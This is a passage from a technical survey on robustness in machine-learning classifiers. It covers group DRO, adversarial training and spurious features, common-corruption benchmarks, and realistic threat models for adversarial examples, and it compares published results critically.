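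The strong penalty on the network's weights was 10,000 times the usual one, and early stopping meant one pass through the data instead of 300. Under either restriction, the network can no longer fit all the training data, so the objective determines which groups the errors affect. ERM allows errors on the smallest groups because these hardly affect the average loss, and its worst-group accuracy drops far below 60%. Group DRO keeps the loss on these groups down.

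Models also generalise worse on small groups. Sagawa and colleagues allowed for this by adding C/√n_g to the loss of a group with n_g images, where C is a constant. This adds about 0.13C for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.02C for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

A simpler method samples every group equally often instead of searching for a worst case. After tuning, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for ERM, 88.0% for equal sampling and 91.4% for group DRO. Most of the gain comes from knowing the groups, and the worst-case objective adds only 3.4 points. The worst-case objective mattered more on MultiNLI, a language task in which words such as "never" correlate with contradiction between two sentences. Equal sampling scored 64.8%, slightly below ERM's 66.4%, while group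 DRO scored 77.7%.

These figures favour group DRO in two ways. Sagawa and colleagues chose its settings on a validation set with balanced backgrounds, and they acknowledge that tuning would be harder on a skewed one. *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (2026) also points out that the test measures accuracy on the same groups that the training protects. However, group DRO can work without exactly the right groups. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Group DRO then reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when it used the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

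Reweighting fails when a group is missing. When Roder and Schweighofer removed both minority groups from the training set, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2% to 27.6%, below ERM's 33.4%. Their method cuts out the birds and pastes them onto backgrounds from other images, much as Sagawa and colleagues did when they built the data set. It reached 92.2% without any minority images, but people had to mark the bird's position in 287 images.

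### A robust classifier that fails the minority

Group DRO changes how much each image counts, whereas adversarial training alters the images without changing the group proportions. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, note that divergence-based ambiguity sets seem to lack the close connection to adversarial training that Wasserstein sets have.

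In a small example, the label is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. Each image has a bird feature equal to 0.4 times the label and a background feature of +2 for water or −2 for land. In training, the background matches the bird in 95 of 100 images. An alteration may change each feature by up to 0.5.

| Classifier | Accuracy, training images | Accuracy under attack, training images | Worst-group accuracy, no attack |
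|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Bird only | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A classifier that uses only the background gives a score of 2 or −2, which an allowed alteration can move only as far as 1.5 or −1.5. Its predictions therefore never change, but it misclassifies every minority image. If the classifier uses only the bird, an attacker can turn a score of 0.4 into −0.1 and cause an error every time. Adversarial training therefore favours the classifier that uses the background, while group DRO favours the one that uses the bird.

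Turning the training data into a test set with balanced backgrounds requires switching the background of 45 of the 100 images. That is a distance of 4, far outside the ball of radius 0.5 that adversarial training covers.

Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) combine the two methods in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*. Their adversary can change the group proportions freely and also move the images within each group. They measure movement in the network's features and allow ε/√n_g in a group of n_g images, so waterbirds on land can move about eight times as far as landbirds on land. This addresses a weakness of group DRO, which treats the 56 training images of waterbirds on land as representative of all such birds. They report that their method still performs well when the images within a minority group change, whereas existing methods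 fail.

### How the norm affects reliance on spurious features

In the example above, the attack could erase the bird but not the background. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows that adversarial training with l1 or l2 alterations can increase reliance on a spurious feature even when that feature is no harder to alter than the core one.

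Their model is a linear regression with Gaussian features, where the output is a weighted sum of the core features plus noise. The spurious features correlate with the core features but carry no further information about the output, so ordinary training gives them zero weight when there is enough data.

By the dual-norm rule, an alteration of size ε can move the prediction by at most ε‖w‖\*, where w is the vector of weights. Let σ² be the mean squared error without alterations. The errors are Gaussian, so their average size is about 0.80σ, and the adversarial loss is

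average of (|error| + ε‖w‖\*)² ≈ σ² + 1.6εσ‖w‖\* + ε²‖w‖\*²

Adversarial training thus accepts some extra error in exchange for a smaller dual norm. Two features are enough to show what follows. Let the core feature have a standard deviation of 1 and a true weight of 1. The spurious feature has a standard deviation of s and a correlation of ρ with the core feature. Suppose training reduces the core weight to 1 − a and gives the spurious feature a weight of b. The mean squared error then rises by

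a² − 2abρs + b²s²

The argument has three steps:

1. Start with b = 0. A small a reduces the dual norm by a but raises the error by only a², so some reduction of the core weight is always worthwhile.
2. The predictions are now too weak. A small spurious weight b partly corrects them and lowers the squared error by about 2abρs.
3. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much b adds to the dual norm.

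For l2 alterations, the dual norm is √((1 − a)² + b²). A small b adds about b²/2 to it, which is negligible compared with the benefit, so training always gives the spurious feature some weight. For l1 alterations, the dual norm is the larger of the two weights, so a small b adds nothing.

For l-infinity alterations, the dual norm is (1 − a) + b, so b adds its full size to the norm. Putting the same weight back on the core feature would increase the norm by the same amount and lower the error by about 2ab. The spurious feature is therefore the better choice only if ρs is greater than 1. With a correlation of 0.9, its scale must be more than 1.11 times that of the core feature.

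Moayeri and colleagues explain the difference by how each limit constrains the attacker. With an l1 or l2 limit, the attacker has to divide one budget among the features, so spreading weight across them helps protect the model. With an l-infinity limit, the attacker can change every feature by ε at once, so spreading the weight protects the model only if the additional features are large compared with ε. In their simulations with strong l1 attacks, the share of squared weight on spurious features approached the share of features that were spurious, which would be 60% if three out of five were spurious.

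### Tests on trained image networks

Moayeri and colleagues then examined 20 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Ten were trained with l2 alterations and ten with l-infinity alterations. For Waterbirds, the researchers retrained only the last layer of each network and measured how much lower its accuracy was on the minority groups than on the majority groups. This gap was larger than for ordinary networks in all ten l2 networks and in six of the ten l-infinity networks.

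They also used ImageNet-9, which has nine broad classes and includes versions with swapped backgrounds. They compared accuracy when the new background came from the same class with accuracy when it was random. Nine of the ten l2 networks and five of the ten l-infinity networks had a larger gap than ordinary networks. For one type of network, the relative drop in accuracy was 9.7% after ordinary training and 18.9% after l2 training with ε = 5.

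The evidence is strong for l2 training and weak for l-infinity training, where five or six out of ten is about what chance would produce. The l2 result may have another explanation. The l2 training that raised the drop to 18.9% also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 75.8% to 56.1%, and a network that recognises objects less well may depend more on backgrounds for that reason alone. The adversarial training also took place on ImageNet, so the Waterbirds result reflects features the networks had already learned and does not show what adversarial training on Waterbirds would do.

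Moayeri and colleagues also added a colour tint that correlated with the class to CIFAR-10 images and trained networks on them using standard training. When the test images had the same correlation, a stronger correlation gave higher accuracy under attack, and the advantage was up to four times as large as on unaltered images. A network can therefore achieve higher accuracy under attack on such a test set by relying on a spurious feature.

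Some networks adversarially trained with l-infinity perturbations relied on backgrounds less than ordinarily trained networks did. Moayeri and colleagues say their theory does not explain this. In their model, ordinary training already gives spurious features no weight, so adversarial training cannot reduce reliance on them.

### When l-infinity perturbations help

In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026), the core feature is noisy, so even the best ordinary classifier also uses the spurious one. Each feature is Gaussian. The core feature is centred at μ₁ times the label. The spurious feature is centred at μ₂ times the label with probability ζ and at −μ₂ times the label otherwise. A feature is easy to separate if its two centres are far apart relative to its spread.

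Standard adversarial training recomputes the alterations at every step, which makes it hard to analyse. Wang and colleagues replace it with a two-stage proxy:

1. Fit a linear classifier to the original data.
2. Move every training example once, by ε, in the direction that most reduces this classifier's margin.
3. Fit a second classifier to the altered data.
4. Compare the two classifiers on unaltered data in which the spurious feature matches the label half the time.

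They find that l-infinity perturbations improve accuracy on the balanced data over a wide range of conditions if the spurious correlation is moderate. If the correlation is strong, these perturbations improve accuracy only when the core feature is easier to separate than the spurious one; when the spurious feature is easier to separate, both l2 and l-infinity perturbations reduce accuracy.

Comparing averages roughly shows why. Suppose both features have centres at 1 and −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the spurious feature matches the label 70% of the time. In the direction of the label, the core feature averages 1 and the spurious feature averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. An l-infinity alteration of 0.1 lowers each average by 0.1, which removes 10% of the core signal but 25% of the spurious signal. A second classifier fitted by least squares then relies relatively more on the core feature.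 If the spurious feature instead has centres at 2 and −2 and matches the label 95% of the time, its average is 1.8. The same alteration removes only 5.6% of the spurious signal, compared with 10% of the core signal, so the second classifier relies relatively more on the spurious feature.

An l2 alteration is proportional to the first classifier's weights, which are in a ratio of about 1 to 0.22 at a match of 70%. An l2 alteration of comparable size, 0.14, removes about 14% of the core signal but only 7.5% of the spurious signal, so reliance on the spurious feature increases.

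Wang and colleagues confirmed the pattern on synthetic data and saw it again when they recomputed the alterations at every training step. But these results are all for linear classifiers on Gaussian features. In their theory, they use an ε of 0.01, a hundredth of a standard deviation, which is small for an attack. They leave tests on real data for later because separability is hard to measure there.

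It is therefore unclear what l-infinity training would do on Waterbirds. The correlation of 95% is strong, so by this analysis this training would help only if birds are easier to separate than backgrounds. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports an experiment that reversed the task, so that the network had to identify the background while the bird was the misleading feature. The network relied on the bird, which casts doubt on the common assumption that backgrounds are easier to separate.

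## Corrupted and newly collected photographs: tests against shifts that no one optimised

Fog, camera shake or heavy compression can change every pixel of a photograph but leave the object and its surroundings in place. Nobody picks these changes to raise a particular network's loss. They are a milder test of adversarial training than Waterbirds, where the background switches.

Adversarial training helps networks cope with noise and most kinds of blur, but it usually makes fog and low contrast harder. The argument that it should also help in bad weather starts from the many patterns in photographs that predict the label in the training data but are easy to disrupt. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, give texture as an example, since networks can classify well from it but weather and digital artefacts distort it. An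 attacker can disrupt the same patterns on purpose, so an adversarial example is a kind of worst-case distribution shift. If adversarial training makes a network rely less on these patterns, the network should also cope better with bad weather.

### The corruption benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made by applying 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to ordinary test images. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (such as snow and fog) and digital changes (such as low contrast and JPEG compression). Researchers train networks on clean images and usually report average accuracy over all the corruptions.

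Small details of these tests can change the measured accuracy a lot. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, trained an ImageNet network on noisy images and tested it on the most severe Gaussian noise. It was 57% accurate when they added the noise themselves, but only 10% accurate on the published ImageNet-C files, which are compressed, a difference that a person can hardly see.

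### Errors in noise and nearby adversarial examples

Ford and colleagues also found a mathematical link between random noise and adversarial examples. Take a linear classifier, whose decision boundary is flat, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of an image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. If the boundary is at distance d, then

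error rate in noise = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t. Suppose σ is 0.1 and the classifier gets 1% of the noisy images wrong. Then d is 2.33 × 0.1, or about 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a typical noisy version of it is 0.1 × √3072, or 5.5, away from the original. An error rate of 1% at a distance of 5.5 therefore implies an adversarial example more than 20 times closer.

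Neural networks are not linear, but when Ford and colleagues used PGD to look for the nearest error around CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images, most of the distances were close to this prediction. A related result holds for every classifier. If it misclassifies a share μ of the noisy versions of an image, with μ below one half, then at least half of those noisy versions lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For that median distance to be 0.5 when σ is 0.1, the classifier can misclassify at most about 3 in 10 million noisy versions.

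Adversarial training can also reduce errors in random noise. If it moves a flat boundary from a distance of 0.1 to 0.2, the error rate in noise with σ = 0.1 falls from 16% to 2%. In this way, training on tiny alterations can protect a network from random changes many times larger. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues is an exception. It resists small alterations but does no better in noise, probably because its thresholding filters make it far from linear.

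Ford and colleagues then tested the public CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues on the corruption benchmark. Its average accuracy was higher than an ordinary network's, and it improved on noise and blur. But on the most severe contrast change its accuracy was 55.3%, against 85.7% for the ordinary network, and its accuracy on fog was also much lower. Fog and contrast changes are not random directions in pixel space, so the formula does not apply to them.

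### The frequency account

Yin and colleagues looked for what fog and contrast have in common. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the picture, as in a sky that gradually lightens, and high-frequency waves vary from one pixel to the next, as in fine fur. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies. Gaussian noise contains all frequencies equally, so it has far more high-frequency content than a photograph. Blur mainly removes high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes act mostly on low ones.

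Yin and colleagues added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, always with the same l2 norm. An ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. An adversarially trained network was much better at high frequencies and slightly worse at the lowest ones. When they added stronger noise containing only the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the adversarially trained one. They concluded that adversarial training makes a network rely more on coarse structure, which helps when a corruption damages fine detail but hurts when it damages the coarse structure.

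Yin and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10-C fit this account. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five levels of severity. AutoAugment is a learned mixture of ordinary image transformations. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because the test includes them.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
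| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% | 96.4% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| All corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

On contrast, the adversarially trained network loses only 5 points here, compared with 30 in the figures of Ford and colleagues. Their ordinary network also scored 85.7% at the most severe level, which is odd because the one in this table averaged only 82.3% over all levels. The size of the loss is therefore uncertain, but later experiments also show a loss.

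Whether adversarial training helped overall depends on how one averages the results. Average accuracy on corrupted images rose by 3.7 points, but the mean corruption error, which Yin and colleagues also report, was worse, at 108 for the adversarially trained network against 100 for the ordinary one. This measure divides the error rate on each corruption by the ordinary network's error rate and averages the ratios, so a small loss counts heavily where the ordinary network made few errors. On brightness, for example, the error rate rose from 5.1% to 13.0%, which is a loss of only 8 points but a ratio of 2.6.

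### Non-robust features

Yin and colleagues also trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs that kept only their highest frequencies. These images look almost blank to a person, but the networks were still more than 50% accurate. Yin and colleagues connect this result with the work of Ilyas and colleagues, who showed in 2019 that alterations too small to see contain features that help a network classify new images. These features predict the label but are called non-robust because a small alteration can reverse them, like the weak features in the example of Tsipras and colleagues.

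If the fragile features are useful, better ordinary training may not stop networks failing in noise, because ERM does not discourage the use of such features, however well it works. Better training would be more likely to help if the failures came from a defect in how networks learn. Adversarial training does discourage the use of these fragile features, though the features the network then relies on can be fragile in other ways.

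The frequency account is incomplete. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequencies as fog. If frequency were all that mattered, this network should have coped well with fog, but its accuracy at the fourth level of fog was 71.8%, against 90.7% for an ordinary network. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies, which carry little of a photograph's content, but not low ones. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its data set and architecture as well as its training method, so the CIFAR-10 pattern may not hold for other data sets or architectures.

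Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021) offer another explanation in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*: fog, brightness and contrast changes effectively rescale the adversarial alteration. Suppose the edge of a wing differs from the sky by 80 brightness levels out of 255. If contrast falls to a tenth, the difference shrinks to 8 levels. A network trained with ε = 8 has learned not to respond to changes of that size, so it may not respond to the wing either. Yi and colleagues call this speculation, but it would explain why training on noise with the frequencies of fog did not help.

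### Choosing a smaller epsilon

By 2021, many researchers had concluded that adversarial training does little to improve accuracy on images with common corruptions, or even lowers it. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, noticed that these conclusions came from networks others had trained to resist attacks, with an ε chosen for that purpose. They trained their own CIFAR-10 networks with a range of ε values. At the usual l-infinity ε of 8/255, accuracy on corrupted images was 73.8%, slightly below the 74.6% from ordinary training. At 1/255, it was 82.7%.

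The table shows their results for l2 alterations, on images with pixel values from 0 to 1. An ε of 0 is ordinary training.

| Corruption | ε = 0 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 62.7% | 77.2% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 86.0% | 90.2% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
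| Contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
| All corruptions | 74.6% | 78.2% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

The best ε on average is 0.1, a fifth of the value commonly used against l2 attacks. Most corruptions move an image by between 2 and 10 in the l2 norm, far outside the perturbation set. Performance on fog and contrast gets worse at every ε, so choosing ε better reduces this problem but does not remove it.

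Kireev and colleagues chose ε using the same corruptions they tested on, which could overstate how well the method works. When they used four other corruptions instead, the best values of ε for CIFAR-10 did not change.

A smaller ε also lowers clean accuracy less, which matters because most users' photographs are not badly corrupted. Suppose a camera produces a mixture of clean images and corrupted ones like those in the benchmark. The adversarially trained network of Yin and colleagues loses 9.0 points on the clean images and gains 3.7 on the corrupted ones, so it is better only if more than about 71% of the images are corrupted. Kireev and colleagues' network with ε = 0.1 loses 1.5 points and gains 8.8, so the threshold is about 15%.

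Training on random noise is an obvious alternative to adversarial training. Kireev and colleagues found that a network trained only on noisy images specialises in the exact strength of that noise, and its loss is higher for both weaker and stronger noise. Adding noise to only half the images largely solves this, and accuracy on corrupted images rises from 80.5% to 85.0%. That is higher than any of the adversarial methods reached on their own, but the benchmark includes Gaussian noise, so it partly tests the network on a type of corruption used in training.

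The adversarially trained networks were also better calibrated on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with confidence closer to their accuracy. The average gap was 16.6 points for ordinary training and 10.5 for l2 adversarial training. In a hospital or a car, this could be as useful as the gain in accuracy, because a system with more reliable confidence scores can refer uncertain cases to a person.

The gains were much smaller on larger photographs. Kireev and colleagues found that the best l2 adversarial training on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, raised accuracy on corrupted images from 47.5% to 48.4%. The best l-infinity training gave 47.7% and made calibration worse.

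### AdvProp and other combinations

AdvProp, a method by Xie and colleagues, trains on both clean and adversarial images but normalises them separately. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside the network using their average and spread over a batch of images. AdvProp gives adversarial images their own set of these layers during training. After training, the network uses only the normalisation layers for clean images.

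When Kireev and colleagues ran AdvProp on CIFAR-10, it reached 94.7% accuracy on clean images, close to the 95.1% of ordinary training, and 82.9% on corrupted ones. It scored 88.2% on fog, almost the same as ordinary training, but still lost 8 points on contrast. Its average on corrupted images was only 0.2 points above that of plain l-infinity adversarial training with a well-chosen ε, and training can take up to 50% longer. AdvProp therefore seems most useful for someone who expects fog or wants to keep clean accuracy.

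Kireev and colleagues also tried limiting alterations by how much they change the network's internal features as well as the image's pixels, which approximates a measure of visual similarity. This brought accuracy on corrupted images to 84.1% on CIFAR-10 and 48.8% on ImageNet-100.

AugMix, which trains on random blends of ordinary image transformations, did better without any adversarial examples, reaching 86.6% and 52.3%. Combining the two gave 88.5% and 54.8%. Good augmentation is therefore a better choice than adversarial training if only one can be used, but adding adversarial training to it gains about two points more.

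### How much depends on the baseline

Yi and colleagues report larger gains. At the most severe level of CIFAR-10-C, ordinary training gave 57.8% accuracy, l2 adversarial training 71.0% and l-infinity training 73.8%. The l2 network made this gain without losing accuracy on clean images, where it scored 94.9% against the ordinary network's 94.8%. But l2 training lowered accuracy from 67.0% to 51.1% on fog and from 36.8% to 19.5% on contrast, and lower clean accuracy cannot explain those losses.

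In another experiment, Yi and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 224 pixels a side. This alone raised the ordinary network's accuracy on corrupted images to 68.6%. The adversarially trained networks reached 71.9% and 72.5%, so the advantage of l-infinity training shrank from 16 points to 4. Much of the original gain seems to have come from a weak baseline.

The same doubt applies to their ImageNet-C results, where l2 training raised accuracy from 15.0% to 36.3%. Ford and colleagues measured 38.8% for ordinary training on the same published files. Their network was different, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 24 points between the two baselines. If an ordinary baseline should be nearer 39%, the adversarially trained network has no clear advantage. That would fit better with the gain of about one point that Kireev and colleagues found on ImageNet-100.

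Yi and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect gains. Suppose that moving every pixel of the training images by up to 2r changes the loss by at most κ on average. Then, with probability at least 1 − θ, the expected loss on any distribution within a W∞ distance of r from the true one exceeds the training loss by at most

κ + M√(((2d)^(2D/r² + 1) · log 2 + 2 log(1/θ))/n)

M is the largest possible loss, d is the number of values in an image, D is the largest l1 distance between two images and n is the number of training images. Unlike the certificate of Sinha and colleagues, the bound does not grow with the size of the network, but its exponent makes it useless for photographs. With d = 3,072 and r = 8/255, even the generous assumption that D is only 1 gives an exponent of about 2,033, and the bound is uninformative until n exceeds 10^7,700. The case for adversarial training on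 corrupted images therefore has to rest on the experiments.

### A measurement from 2025

Researchers still use CIFAR-10-C to evaluate adversarial training. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains separate copies of a network on clean images, l-infinity alterations and l2 alterations, and repeatedly averages the copies' weights. The averaged ResNet-18, a small standard network, was 77.8% accurate on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 75.2% for plain adversarial training with ε = 8/255. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the figures were 49.1% and 41.4%.

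The comparison includes no ordinarily trained network, so it cannot show whether adversarial training helped. The 75.2% is also hard to reconcile with earlier work. It is supposed to be accuracy at the most severe level, but Kireev and colleagues' ResNet-18 with the same ε averaged only 73.8% over all five levels.

The comparison is more useful for seeing how robustness to attacks relates to robustness to corruptions. One of its older methods, designed to resist attacks under several norms at once, had the highest accuracy under l-infinity AutoAttack on ResNet-18, at 48.3%, compared with 44.4% for plain adversarial training. On corrupted images, however, it scored only 53.9%, more than 20 points below plain adversarial training. The most attack-resistant network on a leaderboard may therefore do badly on ordinary image corruptions.

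### Photographs and text from new sources

Corruption benchmarks contain real photographs with artificial damage. Newly collected photographs also differ in their objects, angles and settings. Taori and colleagues found in 2020 that improvements on artificial shifts do not necessarily carry over to real ones. Hendrycks and colleagues reported an exception in 2021, when robustness to artificial blur also helped with naturally blurry photographs.

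Kireev and colleagues tested their ImageNet-100 networks on three further data sets. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that people selected because an ordinary network misclassified them. ImageNet-R contains cartoons and other renditions of objects, and Stylized ImageNet contains photographs repainted in the style of artworks.

| Training | Corruptions | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Stylized ImageNet |
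|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.5% | 5.9% | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| l-infinity adversarial | 47.7% | 5.0% | 33.2% | 18.1% |
| l2 adversarial | 48.4% | 5.5% | 33.2% | 17.7% |
| Feature-based adversarial | 48.8% | 6.3% | 33.1% | 17.7% |
| AugMix | 52.3% | 5.5% | 31.5% | 20.1% |
| On stylised images | 53.7% | 6.5% | 35.1% | 62.5% |

Adversarial training makes almost no difference to accuracy on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. AugMix gains almost 5 points on corruptions but loses 1.7 on renditions, which is the problem Taori and colleagues described. The only large gain comes from training on stylised images and testing on other stylised images. Kireev and colleagues had tuned these networks for corruptions, so tuning for the new data sets might have helped a little, but it would have required examples of the shift.

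Results on text are more favourable. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, with adversarial changes to the numbers that represent each word, and tested it on text from other sources. They trained one model on transcripts of telephone calls to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Compared with ordinary training, l-infinity training raised its accuracy from 82.5% to 84.1% on letters and from 81.6% to 83.6% on face-to-face conversations. Models trained on short film reviews by experts also did slightly better on long reviews by the public after adversarial training. But in a sentence-similarity task, a model trained on video captions did slightly worse on image captions. Most of the gains are one or two points, but they come from real changes of source, and adversarial training had little effect on accuracy for the original source.

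### Transfer and large pretrained models

Many people now fine-tune a network that someone else has trained on a large data set. Adversarial training could be useful in that first stage, even if nobody will attack the final system. The hope is that robust networks learn internal representations closer to human intuitions, which Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues treat as a hypothesis that still needs confirmation. According to Yi and colleagues, Salman and colleagues showed in 2020 that adversarial pretraining can improve generalisation on later tasks.

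Yi and colleagues tested whether the benefit extends to corrupted images. They pretrained networks on ImageNet, fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and measured accuracy at the most severe level of CIFAR-10-C. Accuracy was 68.6% without pretraining, 69.7% with ordinary pretraining and 70.6% or 70.7% with adversarial pretraining, depending on the norm. Adversarial pretraining improved accuracy by about one percentage point over ordinary pretraining, and by up to two points when the fine-tuning was also adversarial.

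Pretraining on much more data may bring larger gains without any adversarial examples. Kireev and colleagues cite 2021 work by Radford and colleagues, in which pretraining on a very large set of captioned images substantially improved robustness to several kinds of shift, including common corruptions. A network that has already seen foggy streets and cartoons of dogs does not have to generalise so far. Yi and colleagues found something similar in language models. Small adversarial changes to the input moved BERT's internal representations less than an untrained network's. They moved RoBERTa's even less, and RoBERTa has the same structure as BERT but more pretraining.

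This makes ordinary training from scratch a poor baseline for deciding whether to use adversarial training today. Someone who wants a classifier to work in fog or with a new camera would normally start from a large pretrained model and add augmentation, so adversarial training has to improve on that. Of these results, the gain of one or two points that Yi and colleagues measured comes closest to such a comparison. But ImageNet is small by current standards, and the gain could be even smaller for a model trained on far more images.

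## The altered stop sign: whether the assumed attacker exists

If adversarial training does little for ordinary photographs, the case for it depends mostly on security, and therefore on whether anyone would attack a classifier in the way the method assumes. In the usual example, someone makes small changes to a stop sign, a self-driving car's vision system no longer recognises it, and the car drives into the junction without stopping.

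Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked what someone who wanted a car to miss a stop sign would do. Subtle changes to the sign take effort and expertise, and may not work on the car's software. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time, in any light and from any angle. The attacker could also put a bag over the sign or cover it with a picture of another one. The researchers who had attacked real stop signs had themselves made conspicuous alterations.

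Signs also blow over in the wind, and some pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. The car therefore needs a control system that can cope with missing and false signs, whichever classifier it uses. A classifier that resists changes too small to see but recognises unaltered stop signs less well is not obviously an improvement.

An altered sign may stay up longer than a fallen one, which would help the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety can delay detection or make an attack easier to deny. But an attacker who fails with a subtle change can still try an obvious one, so a defence against subtle changes alone achieves little. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) also question the motive, because few people stand to make money by harming self-driving cars.

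### Five limits on an attacker

To compare the stop sign with other cases, Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they may do to the input.

| Limit | What the attacker may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Alter a given input so slightly that nobody can tell | None found |
| Content-preserving change | Alter a given input in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
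| Non-suspicious input | Supply any input that looks genuine to a person | Getting past a face recognition camera while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Supply any input that carries a certain content | Spam and malware |
| No limit | Supply anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" reports finding no compelling example of a real product or service where an attacker would have to keep a change undetectable. Yet well over fifty recent papers on defences had assumed something close to this: the attacker receives a random input and may change it by at most ε in some norm.

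The attackers they did find behave differently. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers put up with it because they want to see the fight. Spammers build images from scratch. Malware authors encrypt the harmful part of a program and vary the code that decrypts it. When an app that recognises hot dogs became popular, users fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume.

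Several other standard examples are much like the stop sign. If a driver alters a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, a person will review the photograph. A spray that overexposes the picture prevents human reviewers from reading the plate too. If a cash machine misreads a doctored cheque, the bank will reverse the payment sooner, because the captured image doesn't match the amount.

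An advertiser trying to get past an ad-blocker, one of the examples in Carlini and colleagues, is closer to the assumed attacker. The advertiser has money at stake, controls every pixel of the advertisement and wants it to look much the same to readers. But the advertiser can accept a visible border or a new background, so the attack is still content-preserving.

The taxonomy of Gilmer and colleagues also covers the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge of the model, and who moves first. The order of moves matters a great deal for adversarial training. If a spammer chooses a method without regard to the filter and never adapts it, the messages follow a fixed distribution, and the defender can collect samples and train on them. This is an ordinary distribution shift, even though the spammer caused it on purpose. The worst case over all allowed alterations describes the threat well only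 when the attacker can respond to the defender's model.

### The MNIST network outside its limits

The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues is a good test of whether a defence against small changes also helps against large ones, because it has held up well against the attacks it was built for. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* and ran it on this network. At ε = 0.3, accuracy was still 88.50%, about a point below earlier estimates.

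Gilmer and colleagues imagined a different use for such a network. A social media company wants to detect prohibited pictures of a person, and a harasser who wants to post one can change it in any way that leaves the person recognisable. To imitate this with digits, the researchers let an attacker change any part of the background except pixels within two steps of a bright part of the digit. The network's accuracy fell to 0%.

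They also drew a line at a random angle across each image. This attacker knew nothing about the network's weights, structure or training data, and tried new lines until one worked, which took a median of six tries.

A larger ε would not solve the problem. The images with altered backgrounds are so far from the originals, in every norm, that a perturbation set large enough to contain them would also contain images of other digits. A network trained on that set would have to give the same image two different labels.

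Carlini and colleagues distinguish results like these from breaking a defence. Mądry and colleagues never claimed protection against lines or altered backgrounds, so the results don't refute their claim. They are still a reason not to use the network in any setting where attackers can draw lines.

### Attacks that alter nothing

An attacker can also leave the input alone and hope the model gets it wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test-set attack, and it works against every model that makes mistakes on ordinary test data. It works more often if a defence has lowered clean accuracy. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has a clean error rate of 4.8% with ordinary training and 12.7% with adversarial training, so someone who submits random test photographs until the network misclassifies one will need about 21 on average in the first case and about 8 in the second.

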